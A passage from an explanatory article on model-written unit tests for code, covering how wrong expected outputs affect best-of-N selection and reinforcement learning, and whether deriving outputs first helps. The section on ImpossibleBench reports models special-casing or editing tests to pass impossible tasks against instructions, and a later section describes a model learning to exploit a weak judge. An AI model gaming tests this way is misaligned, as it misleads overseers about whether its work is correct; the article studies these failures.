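| 1.5B, TACO | 5.63% | 5.78% | 12.70% |
| 1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 14.38% | 22.00% | 23.30% |
| 7B, TACO | 14.36% | 18.67% | 24.87% |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 28.56% | 43.01% | 42.65% |

The smaller model's tests were almost useless on TACO, even though there were enough correct programs for the reward model to more than double the accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, the larger model's tests added over 14 points and did slightly better than the reward model.

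Even there, a few reliable tests did better. LiveCodeBench has an average of 2.64 public tests per problem, and choosing programs with those alone gave the 7B model an accuracy of 45.99%. Adding the model's own 32 tests raised this only to 46.15%. TACO has no public tests, so Xu and colleagues used the first of its evaluation tests as a public test. Filtering the smaller model's programs with this test before applying the model's own tests raised accuracy from 5.78% to 13.91%. That comparison overstates the value of the added test, because a program must pass the same test to count as correct.

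A model whose tests improve the choice between programs on one benchmark can worsen it on another. Xu and colleagues used CodeRM-8B to choose among programs written by a 7B model they had trained further. Its tests raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 37.03% to 41.70% but lowered it on TACO from 24.09% to 23.67%.

### Why averages can mislead

Wang and colleagues report output accuracy next to best-of-16 results, with 16 programs and 16 tests per problem. Some of their untrained models had very low output accuracy, although the prompt asked for step-by-step working:

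| Model and benchmark | Output accuracy | Random pick | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, CodeForces | 7.2% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, CodeContests | 12.9% | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 20.6% | 29.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, LiveBench | 27.8% | 36.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, MBPP | 41.3% | 68.0% | 79.6% |

Selection helped in every case, even where the output accuracy was below 12.5%. The two smallest gains may be partly luck, since each best-of-16 figure comes from a single run. Another likely reason for gains at such low accuracy is that the average covers very different problems. A model may write good tests for the easier problems, where it also has correct programs to choose from. On the hardest problems, nearly all its tests may be wrong, but they can't make the choice worse if none of its programs is correct.

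Conversely, a good average can hide problems on which the tests favour the faulty programs. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculated the equivalent of μ for each problem separately. This is the share of correct programs that pass a test minus the share of faulty programs that pass it, averaged over all the tests that some programs pass and others fail. GPT-3.5 had written about 200 programs and 500 tests for each MBPP problem, and 239 problems had both correct and faulty programs. On 52 of them, or 22%, this average was zero or negative. Choosing the program that passed the most tests succeeded on fewer than 9 of those 52.

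With hundreds of tests, the sign of μ on each problem largely determines the outcome. Sun and colleagues had three other models write both programs and tests for LeetCodeDataset, a harder benchmark. Compared with picking a program at random, choosing the one that passed the most tests raised accuracy from 20.5% to 23.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but lowered it from 14.6% to 14.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 20.7% to 17.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

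Sun and colleagues reduce this damage by giving the tests unequal weights. For each test, their method ranks the programs by how many of the other tests they pass, then checks whether the programs that pass this test rank higher than those that fail it. The simpler of two versions gives a positive weight to tests that agree with the others and zero weight to tests that contradict them. The method works without knowledge of which programs are correct. With these weights, the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on LeetCodeDataset rose to 25.0%.

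The weighting works best when the tests as a whole favour the correct programs. If most of them share a misreading, they agree with one another and the correct tests look like exceptions. On the 14 MBPP problems with the most misleading tests, neither version of the method found a correct program more than once.

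## What do wrong expected outputs do to reinforcement learning?

A wrong test can cause one bad choice between programs in best-of-N selection, but in reinforcement learning it also affects what the model writes later, and it does so each time the problem comes up in training. If no rollout returns the wrong answer, the test wastes some training but doesn't push the model toward wrong programs. If some faulty rollouts do return it, training can make the model more likely to write such programs.

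### One wrong test in a group of rollouts

Take the three rollouts for the array exercise again: the correct program, the program that adds the first three elements, and the program that adds the three smallest. On three correct tests they passed 3, 2 and 1. Now add a fourth test with the input [4, 1, 2, 3], for which the right output is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. The table gives each rollout's pass rate, with its GRPO advantage in brackets:

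| Rollout | Three correct tests | Plus [4, 1, 2, 3] → 8 | Plus [4, 1, 2, 3] → 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 3/3 (+1.22) | 3/4 (+1.22) | 3/4 (+1.41) |
| First three elements | 2/3 (0) | 2/4 (0) | 2/4 (−0.71) |
| Three smallest elements | 1/3 (−1.22) | 1/4 (−1.22) | 2/4 (−0.71) |

Every rollout fails the test that expects 8, so each pass rate falls to three quarters of its old value, and so does the standard deviation of the group. GRPO divides each pass rate's difference from the group mean by that standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The same is true for any number of tests. If every rollout fails a test added to K others, a pass rate of r becomes r × K/(K + 1), and the common factor cancels.

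The program that adds the three smallest elements passes the test that expects 6. This narrows its gap with the correct program and ties it with the program that adds the first three, whose advantage falls although its code is no worse. The correct program still passes the most tests. But if the tester writes three tests with this misreading, the correct program passes three of the six tests and the program that adds the three smallest passes four. Their advantages are then 0 and +1.22, so training reinforces the misreading.

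Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in pass rate. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts are correct and fail one wrong test out of a hundred, while the incorrect one passes all hundred. Its pass rate is only one point higher, but its advantage is +3.87 and each correct program's is −0.26. The advantages would be the same if the correct programs had failed every test. A single wrong test can therefore have a large effect late in training, when most rollouts otherwise get the same results.

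### When a program must pass every test

Under the all-or-nothing rule, one wrong test gives every correct program a score of zero. In the example, all three rollouts score zero whether the fourth test expects 8 or 6, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025), a study of training image-and-text models with noisy labels, calls this a "self-gating effect" because the wrong label can't push the model in a harmful direction.

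The lost training can still be substantial. If each expected output is right with probability a, independently of the others, all ten tests for a problem are right with probability a¹⁰:

| Output accuracy | Problems with ten correct tests |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |

Real errors tend to cluster by problem, which leaves more problems with no wrong tests at the same average accuracy.

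When a problem has a wrong test, only a program that contradicts the specification can score 1. A program is more likely to do so if the correct tests are easy. For example, a program that adds the three smallest elements passes two correct tests, [1, 2, 3, 12] → 6 and [2, 3, 4, 1] → 6. If the only other test is the wrong one, [4, 1, 2, 3] → 6, that program scores 1 and the correct program scores 0.

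A program can also pass by treating the test's input as a special case. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models do such things when they can see the tests. In one version of their benchmark, they changed a single expected output in each task, so that no correct program could pass. They told the models to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted it. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures.

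GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the impossible tasks from LiveCodeBench and 76% of those from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects. On the SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the tests, while the Claude models mostly edited the test files. The LiveCodeBench figure may include a few honest passes, because Zhong and colleagues had no standard solutions to check the altered tests against.

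When *ImpossibleBench* hid the tests on SWE-bench, the success rate fell almost to zero. Training with hidden tests should therefore produce few deliberate special cases. The remaining danger is that a program passes a wrong test by accident, or because the program's writer and the test's writer misread the task in the same way. *ImpossibleBench* only evaluates finished models, so it doesn't measure how quickly training would reinforce such programs.

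### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a condition for whether a model improves under an unreliable reward of 0 or 1. It depends on the quantity

J = (share of correct programs that score 1) − (share of faulty programs that score 1)

A perfect reward has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. Let p be the chance that the model writes a faulty program for a given problem. In the simplest version of their analysis, with small training steps, GRPO changes p at the rate

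dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. Faulty programs become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative. In this model, noise with a positive J changes only how long the model takes to reach full accuracy.

When the reward is based on one generated test, J equals μ, a correct program's average lead over a faulty one per test in best-of-N selection. A correct program passes with probability p_u, and a faulty one with probability p_u × p_01 + (1 − p_u)p_00. Both J and μ are the first probability minus the second. Learning would therefore stall at the same output accuracy at which selection breaks even.

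To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changed rollout scores at fixed rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| Correct programs scored 0 | Faulty programs scored 1 | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
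| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for a reward only slightly worse than chance. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun to write answers beyond the length limit, which always score zero and could have lowered J further. None of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one by the time they ended, so they were too short to show whether noise affects only the speed of learning.

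The two runs with J = 0.3 matter most for generated tests. Rejecting correct programs (false negatives) did less harm than accepting faulty ones (false positives), and the formula explains why. With p at 87%, roughly its starting value, J/σ is 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives. The order reverses once p falls below 50%, so false negatives should do less harm than false positives while a model fails most problems, but more once it solves most of them.

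When a program must pass all ten generated tests to earn a reward, almost all reward errors are false negatives. If 90% of the expected outputs are right, a correct program passes all ten tests 35% of the time. With the values of p_01 and p_00 that Wang and colleagues measured, a faulty program passes all ten about twice in 100,000 attempts. J is then about 0.35, close to its value in the run where 70% of correct programs scored zero. That run gained 3.2 points, compared with 8.0 for training with perfect rewards over the same number of steps.

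The comparison is only approximate because Rad and colleagues changed the score of each rollout separately. Some correct programs therefore scored lower than others in the same group, and every correct program had a new chance of being scored correctly. A wrong test usually fails all the correct programs in a group, and it fails correct programs again the next time the problem comes up.

### Noise that changes at every encounter

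How errors are arranged within a group matters as well as how many there are. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four arrangements. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, each with three tests and 16 rollouts per group. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty of −0.25 for an answer without a code block. In each group's grid of test results, they changed passes to failures and failures to passes in one of four ways:

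- one result at a time
- all the results of one rollout
- the results of one test for every rollout in the group
- the whole grid

In each case, any given result had the same chance of being flipped. The noise applied only to training, and the final scores come from the real tests on 90 validation problems. These are the scores at a noise rate of 10%, with results for a second model, GLM4 9B:

| What the noise flipped | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final |
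|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| The whole grid | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| All results of one rollout | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| Single results | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

Before training, the two models scored 0.487 and 0.609. For both, noise that affected the whole group did less harm than noise that affected individual rollouts. Most noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

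One possible reason for the gap involves groups in which every rollout is correct, which should leave the model unchanged. If the noise flips one test for every rollout, all 16 lose the same point and still tie. If it flips single results at a rate of 10%, the chance that none of the 48 results flips is only 0.6%. The rollouts then almost always get different scores for equally good programs, and GRPO scales those differences up to full-sized advantages. Plesner and colleagues also point out that separate errors can change the ranking within a group, but they don't claim to have proved that this caused the gap.

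Flipping the whole grid has a simpler effect. Each pass rate r becomes 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

where A is the advantage without noise. The average still points in the right direction as long as p is below 50%. Plesner and colleagues tested this arrangement at rates up to that limit, with three to six runs per rate. The scores below are averages of two late evaluations:

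| Noise rate | Late score | Change from no noise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 15% | 0.885 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 25% | 0.876 | −1.4 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 |

At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the estimate. The results may also overstate how much noise the model could tolerate while learning to program. The noise did not affect the penalty for a missing code block, and many early answers were cut off before any code, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish the answer. In smaller checks, Llama 3.1 8B reached a best score of 0.651 with 10% noise and 0.658 without it, and Qwen3 8B did about as well on science questions with 30% noise as with clean rewards.

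Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests' real results with predictions from a language model, which saw the program and each test and judged whether the test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the programs' real passes, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were mistaken. The falling score and rising reward suggest that the trained model was learning to write programs that the smaller judge wrongly accepted, though there was only one run with each judge.

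### Errors that stay in the dataset

Flipping one test's result for the whole group is most similar to a wrong expected output. On a yes/no problem, the two have the same effect. On other problems, a flip is harsher because it passes every program that should have failed.

But the noise was much milder in another respect, because Plesner and colleagues redrew it each time a problem came up. With 48 problems per step, each problem came up about 33 times in 260 steps. At a rate of 10%, the noise flipped a given test about three of those times, so the rewards over the whole run still strongly favored the correct answer. If 10% of the expected outputs had been wrong from the start, about 27% of the problems would have had at least one wrong test out of three, and the model would have trained on the same error all 33 times.

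Fresh noise at this rate lowers J slightly on every problem but leaves it well above zero. Errors that stay in the dataset don't affect most problems but can make J negative on a few. The average over all problems looks the same in both cases. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled noise doesn't model persistent blind spots.

The best evidence about lasting errors comes from mathematics, where a wrong answer in the dataset acts like a wrong all-or-nothing test. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong answer "inactive" if the model never produces it and "active" if it sometimes does. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and replaced some answers with strings that the model was unlikely to write. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 24.8 before training to 44.5 with 10% of the answers replaced, 38.7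 with 30% and 36.1 with 50%. Inactive errors can therefore substantially reduce what a model gains from training, even though they never reward a wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues also found that, early in training, the model improved about as quickly on problems with wrong answers as on the others, because learning on the correctly labelled problems carried over to them. Later, the problems with wrong answers fell behind. Yang and colleagues used the early improvement to repair the dataset, replacing an answer with the model's own most common answer when that answer had stayed the same and become more frequent. With half the answers inactive, this raised the score from 36.1 to 44.9.

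Active errors ought to be worse, but a moderate number may do little harm. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested errors that are about as active as possible, replacing correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, training with up to 30% of the answers wrong gave test performance close to that of clean training. But the result depended on the model. On one set of mathematics problems, a Llama model fitted the wrong answers nearly as quickly as the right ones.

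In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that earlier studies found training robust to noise partly because their "wrong" answers included many right ones. When they rechecked one such dataset, they had to remove 16.4% of it. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers that the same model had produced. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were. When half the answers were wrong, five modified training algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO.

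Their second experiment used human errors in training data for turning questions into database queries. In a sample of 600 training examples, 62% needed correction. Training on the uncorrected examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy across five models.

Zhu and Kang disagree with the optimistic studies mainly about high error rates, though they present this as a rebuttal. At an error rate of 10%, lasting errors caused a loss of 1.5%, which is not far from what Plesner and colleagues found with fresh noise. Neither result transfers directly to generated tests, because a program is usually run against several tests and most of them may be right.

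### Graded rewards as a protection

If a wrong test gives every correct program a zero, partial credit should recover some of the lost signal. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, tried this with a reward of

- 1.1 if the program passes every test
- −0.1 if it passes none
- 0.1 × the share of tests passed otherwise

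Suppose a problem has 40 tests, one of them wrong. A correct program passes 39 and scores 0.0975, while a program that passes only 20 scores 0.05. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a difference this small is enough to favour the correct program. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both programs would score zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 competition problems, with around 40 tests for each. They compared an existing set of tests, CodeContests+, with their own set, RobustTests. They also tried RobustTests without the validator, a program that rejects illegal inputs. The scores are for LiveCodeBench:

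| Training tests | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 | 0.89 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 | 0.55 |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02 | 67.21 | 1.19 |

The graded reward helped in every case, and most when the researchers left the bad tests in. This fits the derivation, although the gains are small and the scores come without margins of error. It also fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that the pass rate has no reliable advantage over the all-or-nothing rule when the tests are good.

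The validator rejected about 30% of the raw tests, and a manual check found that about 10% of the remaining tests were invalid and failed correct programs. If those tests had been spread evenly, only about 1.5% of problems with 40 tests would have had no invalid ones, and the all-or-nothing reward would almost never have rewarded a correct program. Training with this reward still produced a good model, so the invalid tests were probably concentrated in a minority of problems.

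A graded reward offers little protection if a faulty program passes every test, including the wrong one. That program scores 1.1 and the correct one 0.0975, because only the faulty program gets the bonus for passing everything. A plain pass rate would give them 1 and 0.975, but if the group contains only two distinct scores, GRPO's normalization produces the same advantages under either reward.

### Training on generated tests

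Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using generated tests as the reward. The tests came from ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, which they had already trained to write tests with the help of labelled ones. After 150 steps, Qwen showed similar gains in program accuracy, test accuracy and best-of-16 results to those from training with the dataset's own labelled tests.

On held-out problems from CodeContests, which also supplied the training problems, only 72.2% of the 4B model's expected outputs were right. At that rate, ten independent tests would all be right only about 4% of the time, so correct programs would rarely earn a reward that required passing every test. Wang and colleagues reward a program for each test it passes, so a wrong test that every rollout fails doesn't change the ranking. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one tester and one pair of runs, and a less accurate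 tester might have done much worse.

*ATGen* (2025) compares testers more directly. It trained a code-writing model with tests from either its own tester, also called ATGen, or UTGen, the tester of Prasad and colleagues. The share of tests that the model's programs passed stayed low with UTGen's tests and was much higher with ATGen's. The paper concludes that ATGen's tests give a better training signal. However, if each pass rate was measured on the tester's own tests, wrong expected outputs would lower UTGen's rate even if the programs were equally good. The tests may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of output accuracy.

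No published run appears to vary only the share of wrong expected outputs while leaving the same errors in place throughout training. The closest substitute is Zhang and colleagues' comparison with and without the validator. Leaving the invalid tests in lowered the score by 1.8 points with the all-or-nothing reward and by 1.2 points with the graded one. However, those tests had illegal inputs, and their expected outputs came from running a reference solution rather than from a model trying to work them out.

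## What does it mean to derive the output before writing the test?

To derive an expected output, a model writes out the steps from the input to the answer before it writes the test. The order matters because most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can't go back to change what they have written. If the model writes the expected output first, any explanation it adds can justify that value but can't correct it.

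### A prompt that asks for a derivation

In their prompt, Wang and colleagues ask the model for a new test example "instead of providing the final script". Without those words, a model given a coding problem may start solving it. They want the example to be accurate, in the right format and useful for distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones. The rest of the prompt explains how to produce such an example.

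The model should start with an input it can "reliably handle". This guards against inputs that are legal but too long or complicated to work out by hand. It also makes the model more likely to choose easy inputs, which is one reason the prompt also specifies discriminating power.

The next instruction is "then compute the output step by step", which guards against an answer that only looks plausible. If the model is still unsure of the output, it should change the input, since a test writer, unlike someone writing a program, can swap a hard problem for an easier one. Under direct emission, once the model has written the input, it must follow it with some output, however doubtful. Being allowed to change the input helps only if the model notices that it is unsure.

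The model should fill in three labelled fields, for the input, the output and an explanation, only after it has done all this working. Otherwise it could fill them in immediately and add the working later. The labels also let a program find the test at the end of a long answer, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still got the format wrong in 9% of its tests. The explanation comes after the output, so it can help a reader but can't improve the output.

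In one published example, a model changes its input. The task is to choose courses that don't overlap and give the highest total happiness. (The appendix mistakenly prints the array exercise above this example, but the real task is clear from the model's reasoning.) ReasonFlux-Coder-4B drafted three courses with happiness values of 5, 6 and 4, of which a student could take two. The first two were on Monday, in periods 1 and 2. The model decided that they overlapped, which made the answer 6 + 4 = 10. Later it noticed that they didn't, so the right answer was 5 + 6 = 11.

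It extended the first course to cover both periods, which made the overlap real and 10 the right answer. It could also have kept the input and changed the output to 11, but the new input makes the test more demanding. A program that ignores overlaps returns 11 for both inputs, which is correct only for the original.

Reasoning like this takes much more text than a single assert line, which is a few dozen tokens at most. The model's answers averaged 1,611 tokens on MBPP and 4,706 on CodeForces, even after training had shortened them by about a third.

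### One input, two outputs

Suppose a model has chosen the input [5, 1, 2, 3] for the array exercise and must state the output immediately. A plausible answer is 6, the sum of the three smallest numbers. If the model then has to explain the 6 it has already written, it may say that the three parts begin with 1, 2 and 3, although the array can't be cut that way.

In a derivation, the model first lists the places where the second and third parts can begin:

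- at the 1 and the 2: 5 + 1 + 2 = 8
- at the 1 and the 3: 5 + 1 + 3 = 9
- at the 2 and the 3: 5 + 2 + 3 = 10

The model then writes 8, the smallest total, as the expected output. Each line is an easy sum that includes the 5, so 6 is never a candidate. The last step only requires finding the smallest of three numbers already in the text.

The derivations Wang and colleagues publish for this exercise look much the same. For [4, 1, 5, 2, 6], ReasonFlux-Coder-14B listed all six cuts, with costs of 10, 7, 11, 11, 15 and 12, and gave 7 as the output.

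### What written steps add

The idea is older than today's reasoning models. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a model asked for a direct answer has to compute it in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can't spend more computation on a harder problem. They trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" first, which gives the model more computation and lets it refer back to earlier results. They also hoped that writing definite values would stop small internal errors from building up, and that people could find mistakes by reading the steps.

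One of their tasks was close to working out an expected output. A model saw a Python function and an input and had to predict what the function would return. In the scratchpad version, it wrote out each line as the program would execute it, with the values of the variables after each one. These are the shares of correct answers after fine-tuning:

| Task | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
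| Evaluating polynomials | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Short synthetic programs | 20% | 41.5% |
| MBPP programs, small training set | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| MBPP programs, enlarged training set | 5.1% | 17.3% |

For the MBPP programs, the model had to predict the correct output for all three inputs. On these programs, the scratchpad helped only after Nye and colleagues added about 17,000 programs to the training set, so the model first had to learn to trace real code.

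The scratchpad models also saw more information in training, which could have explained their advantage. To check this, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The scratchpad training gave no significant benefit, so the models apparently needed to write the steps while answering.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), unlike *Show Your Work*, tested steps written after the answer. Models did about as well that way as with no reasoning. Extra computation without written steps didn't help either.

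*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, can compute with and without written steps. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, however long the input. The same limit holds if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number can grow as any polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Researchers believe that this second class is much larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

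These results are about what some transformer could compute, not what a particular trained model does. They also don't rule out a correct direct answer to the array exercise, because a circuit of fixed depth can compare all the numbers in parallel, find the two smallest after the first, and add all three.

The purpose of written steps is clearer when each part of a calculation depends on the one before. In another exercise from Wang and colleagues, a program tests a row of devices in order, skipping any whose battery is empty. Each test lowers the battery level of every later device by one, though never below zero. For [1, 0, 2, 0, 3], the 14B model wrote the levels as [1, 0, 1, 0, 2] after the first test and [1, 0, 1, 0, 1] after the second, then counted three tests. Someone who answered without writing the steps would have to keep track of those changes mentally.

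Some experimental networks take extra steps without writing them out, by running the same layers repeatedly before they produce a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such networks can match the deterministic computations of written reasoning in the same number of rounds.

### When the model commits to an answer

Diffusion language models start with a blank stretch of text and can fill in its positions in any order, so the order in which they choose words can differ from the order in which the words appear. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), ordinary models became significantly less accurate when they had to put the answer before the reasoning, while diffusion models stayed about as accurate. The diffusion models tended to settle the words of the reasoning early and leave uncertain tokens, such as the answer, until later.

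*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that a diffusion model can settle on its answer before it finishes the reasoning printed above it. When the prompt gave the answer its own slot, making the model fill that slot later improved accuracy for all three models in the study. Whether a model derives the output first therefore depends on when it commits to that output. A model that writes from left to right commits when it writes the output down.

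*Post-Reasoning* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that models without a thinking mode do better when a prompt asks them to answer immediately and then justify the answer. In a comparison using three models, asking for a justification worked better than asking for a statement of confidence, which worked better than asking for a summary. The justification came too late to change the answer, but the model read the request and three worked examples before answering, and either could have influenced the result. Asking for an explanation after a unit test may bring a similar benefit, though the study did not test this.

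### Is one output easier than a whole program?

Wang and colleagues think it often is, but *ATGen* takes the opposite view, because predicting an output requires understanding how inputs map to outputs, which is what a program has to express.

How to derive the output depends on the problem. Many competition problems are hard because the inputs are long and trying every possibility would take too much time. A test writer can choose a short input and try every possibility, as in the derivation for [5, 1, 2, 3].

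The battery exercise is different because the obvious program just follows the instructions in the problem statement. A derivation follows the same instructions by hand, with more chances for error. Nye and colleagues noted that 2021 models often couldn't predict a program's output even when they could solve the problem the program was written for. For exercises of this kind, writing the program may be easier than deriving the expected output.

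### Other ways to put the working first

*DuET* (2026) treats choosing an input and predicting its output as separate stages, and describes predicting the output as still difficult. Some systems use a separate prompt for each stage. *CoSPlay* (2026) first prompts the model to list the problem's constraints, construct an input and check it. A second prompt then supplies the input and requests a step-by-step trace, followed by the output.

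Li and Yuan also separate the stages. A model in the role of "Designer" writes the inputs, and one in the role of "Calculator" receives them one at a time. The Calculator writes a thought and some Python code, sees the result of running it, and repeats this until it is ready to write the assert line. It can't exchange a difficult input for an easier one. After five rounds without a test, the system makes it give a final answer.

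Li and Yuan also tried a Calculator without Python, but its prompt doesn't ask the model to show its reasoning, and the example in the prompt goes straight from the input to the assert line. This version generates the input and output in separate steps, but the model still writes the output without deriving it first. Comparing it with the full system therefore can't show how much written reasoning would help without code.

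Prasad and colleagues use a single prompt with several headings. The model receives a faulty program, suggests what kind of input would expose the fault, and reasons through to a specific input. Under the next heading, it works out what a correct program would return and then writes the output. The prompt has no step for going back to change the input.

When they use the tests for debugging, they handle doubtful outputs by sampling eight derivations from the model for the same input and using the most common answer. If fewer than half of the derivations agree on it, they discard the test. Unlike the prompt of Wang and colleagues, this method doesn't rely on the model to detect its own uncertainty.

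### How a derivation can go wrong

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad stores intermediate results but doesn't ensure that each one follows from the last.

The risk grows with the length of the input. If a model gets each sum right 99% of the time, it gets all 36 cuts of a ten-number array right 70% of the time. Many of those mistakes would be harmless because they wouldn't change the smallest total, but in the battery exercise a mistake can affect every later step. With 100 devices and the same accuracy per step, the model gets every step right 37% of the time.

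Nye and colleagues had to leave out more than half of the MBPP test problems because their traces didn't fit in the 512 tokens the model could write. Newer models can write far more. Long working is still hard to use reliably, but it can be better than none. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which studies counting in long inputs, found that both models tested were more accurate when they thought before answering. Without thinking, they were right only 13% to 29% of the time in one set of runs.

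Heavy arithmetic makes the output hard to derive even when the input is short. Writing out a step helps only if the model can do that step directly. In the polynomial task, the scratchpad gave each term its own line, but the model still had to work out a term such as −7x² in a single step, and even after fine-tuning it got only about half the answers right. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but many competition problems have very large answers even for small inputs. Li and Yuan avoid the problem by having Python do the arithmetic.

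A misreading of the problem is harder to catch, because the working can be correct at every step. Suppose a model thinks the array exercise asks for the smallest sum of any three elements. For [5, 1, 2, 3] it lists the four possible sums, 8, 9, 10 and 6, and correctly picks 6. Checking the sums won't reveal the error. A vote among eight derivations won't either, if most of them misread the problem in the same way. The sample in the problem statement won't help, because it fits both readings. A similar problem may explain why reasoning first helped so little when Konstantinou and colleagues left a faulty program in the prompt.

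Finally, the stated output may not follow from the working. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that a model can ignore its own written steps when answering. A model inclined towards 6 from the start could list 8, 9 and 10 and still put 6 in the output field, and a program that extracts only the input and output would miss the contradiction. The model could also adjust the steps to fit 6. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a study that found this kind of rationalisation in 7% to 13% of cases across production models.

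Training data can contain the same mismatch. Prasad and colleagues run a reference solution to get the correct output, then ask a model to explain it. In the training examples, they put the explanation before the output, as if the output had been derived from it. The worked example in their prompt uses a function that checks whether a string contains every vowel. The stated output is False, but the explanation concludes that the output is "not accepted". A model trained on many such examples could learn that its answer doesn't have to match its working.

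## How much more accurate are tests when the output is derived first?

Models predict outputs far more accurately when they can reason first, at least when they can see the program. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted what programs would return for 93% of short inputs with reasoning turned on and 46% with it turned off. A model writing a test has only the problem statement and must also choose the input. There appears to be no published experiment on test writing that changes only whether the model derives the output first. The closest experiments also change something else, such as by adding a Python interpreter.

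### TestChain

In Li and Yuan's TestChain, the Designer writes ordinary and edge-case inputs, and the Calculator works out each output by alternating between written thoughts and Python code. Each piece of code can use variables from earlier pieces.

One of their examples uses an exercise that asks whether repeatedly moving the last element of a list to the front can put the list in order. For the input [3, 1, 2], the Calculator took these steps:

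- It ran code to check whether the list was already in order, and got False.
- It ran a loop that moved the last element to the front up to three times, compared each result with the sorted list, and got True.
- It wrote an assert line that expects True.

The loop is almost a complete solution to the exercise. Python did the shifting, so the example is weak evidence of whether the model could have worked out the answer in writing. With very simple inputs, the Calculator sometimes skipped the code. For example, when it had to split "()" into groups of balanced brackets, it wrote one sentence of reasoning and then the test.

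Li and Yuan compared TestChain with a prompt that asks for whole tests at once. On the hard problems, they also tested the Calculator without Python, which writes each output with no working. All the prompts included a worked example. These are the shares of correct tests:

| Method | GPT-3.5, HumanEval | GPT-4, HumanEval | GPT-3.5, LeetCode-hard | GPT-4, LeetCode-hard |
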